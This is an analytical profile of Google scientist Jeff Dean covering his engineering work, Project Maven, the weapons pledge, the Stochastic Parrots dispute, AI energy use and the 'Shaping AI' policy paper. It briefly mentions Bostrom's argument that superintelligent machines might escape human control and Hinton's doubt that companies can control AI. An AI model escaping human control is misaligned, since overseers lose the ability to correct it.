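# Jeff Dean on AI progress, AI risk and responsible development at Google

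## Dean's work at Google and his first commitments on AI, 1999 to 2019

Jeff Dean is an American computer scientist who joined Google in 1999, when it had about 25 employees, and left in August 2026 to co-found a company called Discovery Loop. He designed much of the software Google runs on, helped found its neural-network research team, Google Brain, and by 2018 was head of AI at the company, though DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014, had its own leadership. He later became chief scientist and co-led the Gemini models. His views on AI carried weight because he had built the software and then directed many of the people who used it.

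Dean first worked on Google's advertising system. He then spent years on the search programs that fetch web pages, index them and answer queries. After that he worked on MapReduce, Bigtable and Spanner, which spread computation and storage across large numbers of machines. By the time he turned to AI, he had a decade of experience making many computers work together as one system.

### Neural networks and the need for compute

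A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numerical weights rather than from rules that someone wrote down. To train one to name what is in a picture, engineers collect many pictures with labels such as "truck" or "pigeon", an example Dean gave to Saunders (2019) in *First Person*. The network guesses a label for each picture, and a procedure called backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network can label new pictures. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but training requires an enormous number of them, so the size of the network that anyone can train depends on compute, the amount of calculation available.

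Dean ran into this limit as a student. In 1990, at the University of Minnesota, he wrote a four-page thesis, with some 30 pages of code, on splitting backpropagation across the 32 processors of a parallel computer. He compared data parallelism, in which every processor holds a copy of the whole network and works through its own batch of examples, with model parallelism, in which each processor holds a different part of the network and the examples pass from one to the next. He thought 32 processors would be plenty, but he told Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a 2025 podcast interview, that neural networks needed about a million times more compute before they worked on real problems, and that this much became available only around 2008 to 2010.

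The million is a round figure given from memory. Dean credited the increase to Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, but that probably can't account for all of it. A doubling every 18 months, the popular version of the law, compounds to about ten-thousandfold over twenty years. The obvious candidate for the remaining factor of a hundred was the use of many machines to work on one network, which was Dean's speciality.

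Dean had already seen how scale could help computers handle language. Around 2007, Google's translation researchers won a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a system that took 12 hours to translate a sentence. It relied on a huge table of how often each short sequence of words occurs on the web. Dean spent two or three months with the team and built a compressed table of five-word sequences, drawn from two trillion words of text, that fitted into the memory of 200 machines. Translation time fell to roughly 100 milliseconds per sentence. The table was a crude language model, and Dean was reluctant even to call it "trained". He and his colleague Noam Shazeer told Patel that they had not seen such tables as the beginnings of artificial intelligence.

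Google Brain began in 2011, when Dean ran into Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who spent one day a week at Google, in an office kitchen. Ng mentioned that his students were getting results with neural networks. The two decided to train some with "as much computation as we could throw at the problem", Dean said in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers. In one early project, they fed a network 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos and had it learn to compress each image and rebuild it. One of its units learned to respond to cats, because cats are common on YouTube. In another project, a network learned to turn raw sound into fragments of words, and errors in Google's speech recognition dropped sharply. According to *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), speech recognition on Android phones became almost as good as human transcription.

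Dean and his colleagues called the software behind this work DistBelief and described it in a 2012 paper, *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*. DistBelief combined the two methods from his thesis. It split one network across several machines, then ran many copies of that split network at once, each on a different slice of the data. All the copies read and updated a shared store of weights. A researcher could request a big model on 100 computers and let the program divide the work. Its successor, TensorFlow, did the same job more flexibly, and Google released it for anyone to use at the end of 2015.

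Google also designed its own chip for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, and they tolerate rounding. A chip built only for this work can drop most of the precision of an ordinary processor and use the space saved to fit more multipliers. When Google designed the first TPU around eight-bit whole numbers, which can take only 256 values, Dean's team was not yet certain that a network would run well on them.

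All of this work reflects a belief that Dean described to Reese (2017) in *Voices in AI* in October 2017: "as you add more computational capability, those systems will get more capable." As evidence, he said that many of the algorithms in use that year were 20 or 25 years old and had failed on large problems until computers were powerful enough and there was enough data.

He did not think compute alone was enough. In November 2016 he told Vanian (2016), in *Google Artificial Intelligence Whiz Describes Our Sci-Fi Future*, that learning from unlabelled observation was still unsolved. He also doubted that reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a reward, was ready for open-ended tasks. It had worked well for cooling Google's data centres, where there were about 18 settings to adjust and the power bill gave a clear reward. Making a cup of coffee involves far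 more possible actions and a much vaguer reward. He ultimately wanted a single model that could do hundreds of thousands of things and use that experience to learn the next one. Within about five years, large language models, which are networks trained to predict text, fit much of that description. In 2017 he guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most tasks, was twenty or thirty years away, with "high error bars".

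### Early remarks on risk

Dean said little about long-term risk in these years and was dismissive when he did, though he still saw AI safety as a practical concern. On 11 August 2016, the Google Brain team answered questions from the public on Reddit. Dean wrote there that he was not worried about an "AI apocalypse", which he considered "a completely made-up fear", as Bhuiyan (2016) reported in *The Head of Google's Brain Team*. He was concerned about the lack of diversity among AI researchers. According to a report by the Australian Computer Society (ACS), he also had concerns about "AI safety and policy", which Bhuiyan did not mention.

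Some of Dean's colleagues were less dismissive of the larger question. Seven weeks before the Reddit session, Google had announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper by scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, acknowledged that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been speculative and argued that it should therefore be grounded in real machine-learning research. Dean's tone was closer to that of Google's management. In September 2017, John Giannandrea, who then ran search and AI at the company, was also "definitely not worried about the AI apocalypse", according to Huddleston (2017), in *Google's AI Chief Is 'Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse'*.

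Long-term risk does not come up in Vanian's 2016 Fortune interview. A year later, Reese asked Dean whether a world close to AGI would be good for humanity, and Dean thought it would "almost uniformly be good". He reasoned from the history of farming, where machines took over work that had once occupied nearly everyone and people found other things to do. He expected some job losses, unevenly spread, with repetitive jobs most at risk, and thought it was mainly up to governments to respond.

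By 2018 Dean was giving jobs more emphasis. When Ford asked him what people should worry about, Dean began with changes in the labour force and recalled a 2016 White House group in which about 20 machine-learning specialists and 20 economists had discussed the subject. He wanted governments to help people retrain, and would not say whether a universal basic income might become necessary. Ford was gloomier, expecting AI to take over nearly any routine, predictable task, in offices as well as factories, with rising inequality and quite possibly unemployment for some groups. The farming analogy shows that displaced workers found new occupations in the past, over generations, but leaves open whether they would do so when machines can learn the new occupations too.

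Dean told Ford that he was "not as worried" about superintelligence as Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had argued that machines far more intelligent than people might escape human control. Dean reasoned that researchers can shape how society uses machine learning, and that the results will be fantastic "as long as we make good choices". This is a reasonable answer to the worry that people will misuse AI, but it doesn't do much to address Bostrom's question of whether people would still be making the choices.

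Dean was more specific about problems that engineers could already measure. He told Saunders in 2018 that bias in machine learning was "a big problem". Training data, he said, record the world as it is, including its unfairness, and may not match the cases the system is later used on. For example, a model trained on photographs of North American weddings will do badly on Indian ones. He recommended using better-matched data and, where that fell short, correcting the model's output directly. He also thought people should control whether companies collect data about them and be able to have it deleted.

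### Project Maven and the AI Principles

The argument at Google moved to weapons in 2018. That March, the news site Gizmodo revealed that the company was involved in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme launched in April 2017 that used AI to interpret drone video. Global News reported that Google insisted its technology was for "non-offensive uses only". Many employees were not reassured, because software that picks out objects in drone footage could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) made this point in their report on the employees' protest, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*.

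By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and the number later reached about 4,000. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" (The Washington Times, 2018). They asked Pichai to cancel the project and adopt an enforceable policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. In May about a dozen employees resigned, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by Fortune (2018), though *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) puts the number at dozens. Around 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would leave Maven (*Google to Separate from Project Maven*, Trajectory Magazine). The employees had asked for the project to be cancelled, but Google instead declined to renew the contract (Castelino, 2018, *Google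 Renounces AI Work on Weapons*).

On 7 June Google published its AI Principles. They set out seven objectives: AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go only to uses that fit the other six. Below these came four kinds of application that Google would not "design or deploy":

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, although where there was a material risk of harm Google could still proceed if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
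- weapons, and anything else built or used mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance tools that collect or exploit information in breach of "internationally accepted norms";
- anything whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google added that it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

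The employees' letter had demanded that Google build no warfare technology at all, but Google ruled out technology only on the basis of its principal purpose. The new rule might not even have excluded Maven, because the software's immediate purpose was to analyse images, and whether that "directly facilitates" injury depends on what the Pentagon does with the analysis. Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who had organised an academics' letter against Maven, objected to the surveillance rule in particular, because states dispute what the international norms on espionage and drone surveillance are. He said in Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* that how Google enacted the principles would matter more than the statement. The published text named no outside body to check how Google enacted them, and Google kept the right to adapt its approach over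 time.

The AI Principles were a company document, and Dean's own contribution on record is a defence of them. Ford suggested to him that a small team, perhaps at Google, might develop AGI and in effect decide for everyone, and asked whether regulation had a place. Dean agreed that it had a role if experts informed it, warned against "knee-jerk reactions", and offered the Principles as an example of the care Google was taking. His answer left most of Ford's worry unaddressed, because Google had written the Principles for itself and could rewrite them.

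### The weapons pledge

Dean also personally signed the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The institute announced the pledge in Stockholm on 18 July 2018, with more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals as signers. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) lists Dean among the individuals, alongside Elon Musk and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation.

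The signers agreed that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine". Their moral reason was that nobody might be culpable for such a killing. They also argued on practical grounds that lethal autonomous weapons, "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention", would make killing easier to carry out and harder to trace, and could set off an arms race that no existing institution could manage. They called on governments to pass laws against these weapons. Since no such laws existed, they pledged in the meantime to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them.

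The pledge covers fewer weapons than Google's rule but more kinds of involvement. It applies only to weapons that act without a human decision, which excludes a drone strike ordered by an officer and, on the published descriptions, Maven. Google's rule applied to any weapon, whether or not a human decided to fire it. But Google promised only not to design or deploy weapons, while Dean promised not to "support" their development or use. He made no exception for an employer's contracts and set no end date. The pledge does not define "support". Building a weapon's guidance software would plainly count, but it is much harder to say whether the word covers a scientist who improves a general-purpose model that his company then sells to a military.

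## The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute and the argument over AI's energy use, from 2020

By 2020 a large language model powered parts of the results in Google Search, the company's main product (Fortune, 2020). That autumn a group of researchers, most of them at Google, wrote a paper arguing that the field was making such models too large. Dean and his colleague Megan Kacholia decided it was not fit to publish. Within five months both leaders of Google's Ethical AI team had lost their jobs. One of Dean's objections to the paper concerned energy, and he later co-wrote several studies of how much electricity AI uses.

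### The argument of the paper

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) began *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the environmental harm of large language models. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. They argued that larger models take more electricity to train, while the people who suffer most from climate change rarely benefit from these models. They asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. They wanted researchers to report energy use and to count efficiency as part of a model's quality.

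Bender and colleagues also complained that nobody could know what was in the training data. The text for GPT-2, an OpenAI model, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men. Filtering could skew the data further. The builders of one large dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly sexual, which removed pornography but would also have removed some writing from LGBTQ communities. Bender and colleagues proposed that teams collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

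Language models absorb the prejudices in the text they are trained on. "Stochastic Parrots" cites a study that found BERT, a Google language model, linked phrases about people with disabilities to more negative words. Testers can look for such links, but only for the groups they think to check, and the automatic tools that score text for toxicity are also biased.

"Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from the claim that language models produce text without understanding it. A model's training text contains words but not the intentions behind them, so the paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. It warns that readers supply the meaning themselves and then trust the text too much. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software rendered his "good morning" as "attack them".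 The parrot comparison is now a poor description of what language models can do, since later models solve mathematical and programming problems that weren't in their training data. The warning about trust doesn't depend on that comparison, because people still act on fluent text for which nobody is accountable.

### Google's review and Gebru's departure

The authors submitted the paper to a conference in October 2020, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. Gebru and Dean each emailed colleagues about what followed, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes both emails in full.

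Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. In two months, the policy staff sent her only requests for updates. Then, a week before her holiday, she got about two and a half hours' notice of a meeting, where her manager's manager told her she had to retract the paper by 27 November. When she asked what was wrong with it, she learned that her manager could read her the feedback from a confidential document but she could not know who had written it. She sent a detailed reply, but the order stood. NDTV reported that Google would also have accepted the removal of its employees' names from the paper, but that she refused to do either.

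Gebru then set conditions for staying. By Dean's account, she asked for the exact feedback and the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and wrote that otherwise she would leave and work out an end date. She also emailed an internal list for women at Google Brain and their allies, urging them to stop writing documents about diversity, because "it doesn't make a difference", and to consider how outsiders might put pressure on Google's leaders.

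Google cut off Gebru's account on 2 December. Dean told staff the next day that he respected "her decision to resign", while Gebru wrote on Twitter that he had fired her for the email to the list. Google's message to her, which NDTV quoted from her tweets, cited behaviour in that email "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru had first raised the idea of leaving, offering to go later if Google refused her conditions, but Google made her exit immediate and gave her conduct as a reason, which is closer to a dismissal than a resignation. More than 2,300 Google employees signed a petition that called her exit a retaliatory firing and asked Dean and Kacholia to explain how they had rejected the paper.

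### Dean's reasons for rejecting the paper

The first reason Dean gave was that the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks for review. Gebru's team replied that Google had approved numerous papers that missed this requirement. Dean also wrote in his email that this paper had been approved for submission. Lateness might explain a hurried review, but not why managers ordered a retraction weeks later.

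He also wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research" and, on energy, "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies". This description doesn't fit the published version well. "Stochastic Parrots" discusses a call for "green AI", tools for measuring energy use, and several ways of shrinking a model. One of these is distillation, a technique Dean had helped develop, in which a small model learns to copy a large one. But some of the paper's web sources were accessed in January 2021, after Google's review, so some of this material may not have been in the draft Google reviewed. The paper also repeats, without caveat, a 2019 estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide that turned out to be far too high.

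Dean's objection that "Stochastic Parrots" did not consider recent work on reducing bias was stronger. Even the published version has a great deal on measuring bias and little on technical methods for removing it from a trained model. Its proposed alternative is to choose and document the data more carefully, but a reviewer could reasonably have asked for a discussion of those methods. Such an omission ordinarily leads to a request for revision, so it was a strange reason to demand a retraction. Fortune reported that Gebru and members of her former team disputed Dean's judgement of the paper's quality. The conference accepted the paper nine days after she left.

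### Mitchell's firing, Dean's apology and research review

The paper appeared in March 2021 under four names, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In the slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credited Margaret Mitchell, who had led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, and three people missing from the published list: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. These four match the "four fellow Googlers" Dean had mentioned in his email besides Gebru. Google evidently got most of its employees' names removed from the paper.

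Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Kahn (2021) reported concern that Google was retaliating against her for her activism and support of Gebru. He expected the firing to deepen doubts inside and outside the company about its commitment to ethical AI.

On the same day, Dean announced changes that followed an internal investigation into Gebru's departure. He apologised to staff for how the company had handled it, writing that Google should have shown more sensitivity, and regretted that some employees had come to question their place there. He did not apologise for the decision on the paper, and Google still maintained that Gebru had resigned.

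The day before, Google had put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new central organisation for responsible AI. Dean also promised a clearer process for approving papers. Clearer rules could prevent another quarrel about deadlines, but they would not by themselves stop managers from rejecting a paper because of anonymous feedback, which Gebru had objected to.

Google soon rejected a second internal critique. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie, Dean and other colleagues reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement-learning program, later named AlphaChip, could lay out the blocks of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Satrajit Chatterjee and other Google researchers wrote a rebuttal arguing that older methods and commercial software did as well or better. Google declined to publish it, saying it fell below the company's standards,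 and dismissed Chatterjee in 2022. A team at the University of California, San Diego, later tried to reproduce the method and also got disappointing results. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not first trained the program on other chips, had used far less compute and had stopped training too early. They added that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its TPUs. The first objection is serious, because learning from earlier chips is the method's main attraction. The use in TPUs shows that Google's engineers found the layouts good enough, but not that other software would have done worse.

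### The carbon cost of training

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) gave the 284-tonne figure. Its most energy-intensive example was an architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate networks to find a better design. A Google team had used one to find the Evolved Transformer, a network for translation.

The Google team had reported that the search took 979 million training steps. From this, Strubell and colleagues calculated that it would take 274,120 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia graphics chips. They multiplied the hours by the machine's power, about 1,515 watts, and by 1.58 to allow for cooling and other overhead in an average data centre, which gave 656,347 kilowatt-hours. At the average emissions rate for American electricity, this would produce 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of emissions, about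 as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. They knew that the real search had run on TPUs, but they could not calculate its emissions because there were no public figures for TPU power use.

Google had that information. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, with Dean as a co-author, recalculated the figure using two formulas:

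energy in kWh = hours × number of processors × average watts per processor × overhead ÷ 1,000

emissions in tonnes of CO2e = energy in kWh × kilograms of CO2e per kWh ÷ 1,000

CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, is a single unit for the warming effect of different greenhouse gases. The search ran on 200 TPUs for 6.8 days, or 163.2 hours. Each TPU drew 208 watts, and the data centre, in Georgia, had an overhead factor of 1.10. Multiplying these gives about 7,470 kWh. Electricity there produced 0.431 kg of CO2e per kWh, so the search emitted 3.2 tonnes, 1/88 of the 2019 estimate.

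Most of the difference came from a misunderstanding. To save money, the Google team had searched with a smaller network and smaller batches of data, and had trained only the best designs at full size. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the whole search ran at full size. Correcting this alone brings the estimate down to 15.2 tonnes. The TPUs and the more efficient building account for the rest of the difference. Patterson and colleagues conceded that the necessary details had been scattered across the original Google paper, and they thanked Strubell for her suggestions on their own paper.

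Dean was therefore right that better numbers would make this example much less alarming. But the recalculation came out in April 2021, a month after the Stochastic Parrots paper, so Bender and her co-authors could hardly have cited it. It also showed that large models could pollute as much as the critics feared, though good engineering could avoid most of those emissions. Patterson and colleagues estimated that a single run to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had used 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the disputed figure. GShard, a Google translation model with more than three times as many weights, needed only 24 megawatt-hours and emitted 4.3 tonnes, because it uses a small fraction of its weights for each word.

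Dean and his co-authors focused more on the engineering. They calculated in 2021 that training four of Google's large language models had taken less than 0.005% of the 12.2 terawatt-hours (12.2 billion kilowatt-hours) that the company used in 2019. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) argued that four good practices could cut the energy used in training by up to 100 times. The forecast in their title depended on the whole field adopting these practices. Dean and his co-authors had noted in a footnote to the 2021 paper that if training became cheaper, more people might do it, and total energy use could rise.

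### From a single prompt to Google's total

In July 2024 Google disclosed that its data-centre emissions had risen 13% in 2023 and cited the "AI transition". Dean thought AI was getting too much of the blame. Goldman (2024), in *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*, quoted him as saying that AI was "a very small portion right now but growing fast", and that people applied its growth rate to data centres as a whole. He urged them to look at "all the data" but did not provide any. He also expected progress towards Google's goal of running on clean energy by 2030 to come in jumps, as new power projects opened.

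Later that year, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) estimated AI's share of the world's electricity use in an appendix to their policy paper, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*. They wrote that data centres used about 1% of the world's electricity and that AI had used less than 15% of the electricity in Google's own data centres, so AI's share of the world total would be below 0.15%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 15% figure dates from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and comes from one company with unusually efficient chips. They also left out emissions from manufacturing hardware, because running it emitted far more.

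In August 2025, Google published a direct measurement of the energy used by the machines that answer questions in the Gemini app. Dean was again a co-author of the paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this, ordinary processors and memory used 0.06, and idle reserve machines and data-centre overhead used 0.02 each. The median prompt also accounted for 0.03 grams of CO2e and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

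This is better evidence than the outside estimates it replaced, which differed from one another by a factor of ten or more. A narrower method, counting only busy AI chips in the most efficient data centres, would have given a more flattering 0.10 watt-hours. But Elsworth and colleagues left out training, outside networks and users' own devices, and they covered only text. They chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort an average. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give total electricity use, because it doesn't reflect how much the demanding prompts use.

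Critics concentrated on carbon and water. The paper's figure of 0.03 grams for the median prompt is "market-based", which gives Google credit for clean energy it has bought, even if the power was generated elsewhere. Under the usual rules, as Patterson and colleagues had explained in 2021, a company can offset electricity used in Georgia in July with clean power bought in Montana in November. Google's data centres averaged 94 grams of CO2e per kWh in 2024 by the market-based method and 345 grams when calculated from the local grids. At the local-grid rate, the median prompt would emit about 0.09 grams, three times as much but still very little. The paper had compared its estimate of water use with a much higher one by Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside. Ren objected that the paper counted the water that cools data centres but not the water that power stations use to generate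 the electricity.

A bigger problem is that Google's total energy use can't be inferred from a typical prompt. A billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each would use about 0.09 TWh in a year. *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026) reports that Google used 43 TWh in 2025, up from 31 TWh the year before. Joshi, a longstanding critic of the industry's energy use, wrote that the increase was almost certainly due to generative AI. Google's own account is similar. Its *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* gives a 37% rise in electricity demand, the largest in the company's history. *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026) quotes Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, as saying that its AI infrastructure was growing "faster than the grid is decarbonizing".

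Google's purchases of clean energy helped cut emissions from its own operations and the electricity it bought by 2% in 2025, despite the extra demand. But supply-chain emissions rose 25%, PPC Land reported, and ESG Today attributed much of the increase to building AI infrastructure. Supply-chain emissions include the manufacturing emissions that were set aside as minor in the 2024 appendix. Holmberg put the overall rise at 16%, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon* put it at more than 18%. The figures probably differ because Google's climate target leaves out some of its supply chain. By the second count, emissions were 82% above their 2019 level, though Google had pledged to halve them by 2030. Dean's papers hold up well on how much energy a given task needs, but the 2021 footnote was a better guide to total energy use than the 2022 forecast. Each task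 came to need much less energy, yet Google's electricity use still grew to three and a half times its 2019 level.

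## Chatbots, "Shaping AI" and the Dwarkesh interview, 2022 to early 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two weeks Google employees were asking why their company had no similar product on the market. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had let the public try it only in a few restricted demonstrations. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether this was a missed opportunity. Dean answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported. He said chatbots met a real need but "can make stuff up". 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) includes his example of a model telling someone that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that he was also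 concerned about bias, toxicity and safety.

Dean gave Patel a fuller explanation two years later. Google already had an internal chatbot called Meena, and many employees chatted with it over lunch during the pandemic. But Dean and his colleagues judged chatbots by the standard of a search engine, which should ideally be right every time. They didn't appreciate how useful people would find a chatbot for tasks they wouldn't use a search engine for, such as drafting a note to a vet. So safety was only part of the reason for the delay.

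Competition soon made Google less cautious. The Decoder's *Google plans chatbot search engine and 20 new AI products*, citing The New York Times, reported that managers had declared a "code red", set up a "Green Lane" to speed up reviews of AI products, and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk they would accept. It added that Google meant to hold a search chatbot to a stricter standard. Employees at Google and Meta warned that the pressure could override safety concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Two months after Dean's remarks, chatbots still invented facts, but delay had become a much greater competitive risk. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

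Dean had run his department rather like a university, but that February he also told staff to hold off sharing their work with the outside world, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Researchers could now publish only after Google had had a chance to use their findings in products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. The 2020 dispute had been about managers blocking a critical paper, but Google now had a commercial reason to delay any paper, and such delays also made it harder for outsiders to check its work.

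In April Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Dean became chief scientist of the new unit and Google Research, and reported to Pichai. His first big project was a series of "powerful, multimodal AI models", which became Gemini. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that the merger would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Alba and Love (2023) described it as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind.

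Less than two weeks later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had spent a decade at Google, announced that he had left to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Dean's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, thanked Hinton warmly and pointed to Google's AI Principles. It ended: "We're continually learning to understand emerging risks while also innovating boldly." Hinton wanted companies to understand the risks before going further, whereas Dean proposed to do both at once and gave no reason why that would be safe. Hinton did, however, write that Google "has acted very responsibly", WHDH reported.

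### "Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives"

Dean's fullest published account of what AI might do to society is "Shaping AI," the December 2024 paper whose energy appendix came up earlier. It has nine authors, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company. They interviewed two dozen experts, including Barack Obama, and received comments from Hinton and others. They wrote for themselves, not for their employers. It's hard to know which sentences are Dean's, but he cited the paper to Patel as a statement of his own position.

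"Shaping AI" argued that the AI community was in danger of splitting between people who wanted to leave AI development alone and people who wanted "government overregulation". It proposed that practitioners deliberately steer AI towards the public good, and gave five guidelines. Developers should build tools that help people work instead of replacing them, partly because a person can catch the machine's mistakes. They should look for productivity gains in fields where cheaper output creates more jobs. They should start with drudgery, such as doctors' insurance paperwork. They should expect AI's effects to vary by country, since a rich country may worry about displaced professionals while a poor one has too few. Finally, they should measure results properly, using methods such as randomised trials before wide release wherever mistakes could hurt people, and monitoring afterwards.

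The paper sets out 18 milestones to give researchers targets. Cuéllar and colleagues planned a prize of at least $1 million for each and wanted technologists who had grown rich in the computer industry to fund the prizes. One milestone is a tutor on every child's smartphone, in the child's own language. Another is a "Disinformation Detective Agency", in which international organisations would hold tools for detecting fake images and keep these tools from the public so that forgers couldn't practise against them. The model for this was drug testing in sport.

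The paper gives detailed rules for only one prize, "Rapid Upskilling". To win, someone must design a course of three to six months for full-time workers earning $30,000 a year or less. At least half of those who start must finish, and at least half of those who finish must earn $15,000 more over the following year. The course needs at least 100 such successes and a credible plan to reach hundreds of thousands of people. A course could therefore win even if only a quarter of its entrants got the raise. Even that may be hard to achieve, since Cuéllar and colleagues admit that retraining adults "has had a poor track record". Dean had left the question of a universal basic income open in 2018, but the 2024 paper rejects government subsidy as the long-term answer, so its case on jobs depends even more on retraining.

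The paper sets out seven principles for policymakers, who should weigh benefits as well as risks, publish assessments of AI's effects, apply existing law first, fill the gaps in it, reduce bias, invest in research that the market neglects, and keep revising the rules. The most consequential principle is the preference for existing law. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, the Food and Drug Administration already oversees medical devices that contain AI, and companies are liable for unreasonable risks. Cuéllar and colleagues suggested that such laws, carefully interpreted, might handle "80% to 90%" of the policy challenges. New rules, including safety tests for advanced models that run power grids or air traffic control, would cover the rest.

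They don't explain where the 80% to 90% comes from, and a count of problems gives little indication of how serious the remaining ones are. Applying existing law first makes sense for a faulty medical device, where there is a known product, a regulator and someone to sue. It works less well for a general-purpose model that becomes dangerous before anyone has put it to a particular use, or for harm too large to remedy by suing afterwards.

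### Programmers and elastic demand

The paper's optimism about jobs rests largely on the idea of elastic demand, which is demand that grows more than proportionally when a price falls. Suppose a new tool doubles what each worker produces and the price of the product falls by half. If the elasticity of demand is a constant *e*, customers will buy 2^*e* times as much. Each worker now makes twice as much, so employment changes by a factor of

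2^*e* ÷ 2 = 2^(*e* − 1)

With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as much and employment rises by 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.41 times as much and employment falls by 29%. With an elasticity of 1, employment stays the same.

This calculation assumes that businesses pass on the whole saving and, more importantly, that people still do part of the work. If a machine can do the entire job, customers may buy nearly three times as much without businesses hiring any more workers.

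Cuéllar and colleagues used programmers as their main example. Programmers became far more productive between 1970 and 2020, yet America had 11 times more of them by the end. Farming productivity also rose, but people eat only so much, and the number of agricultural jobs fell fourfold between 1940 and 2020. The contrast is real, but the elevenfold rise doesn't measure the elasticity of demand, because other things changed too. The population grew by 60%, and hardware improved about a millionfold, which created uses for software that nobody in 1970 could have paid for. Much of the demand for programmers came from cheaper computers, and AI that makes programming cheaper won't necessarily have the same effect.

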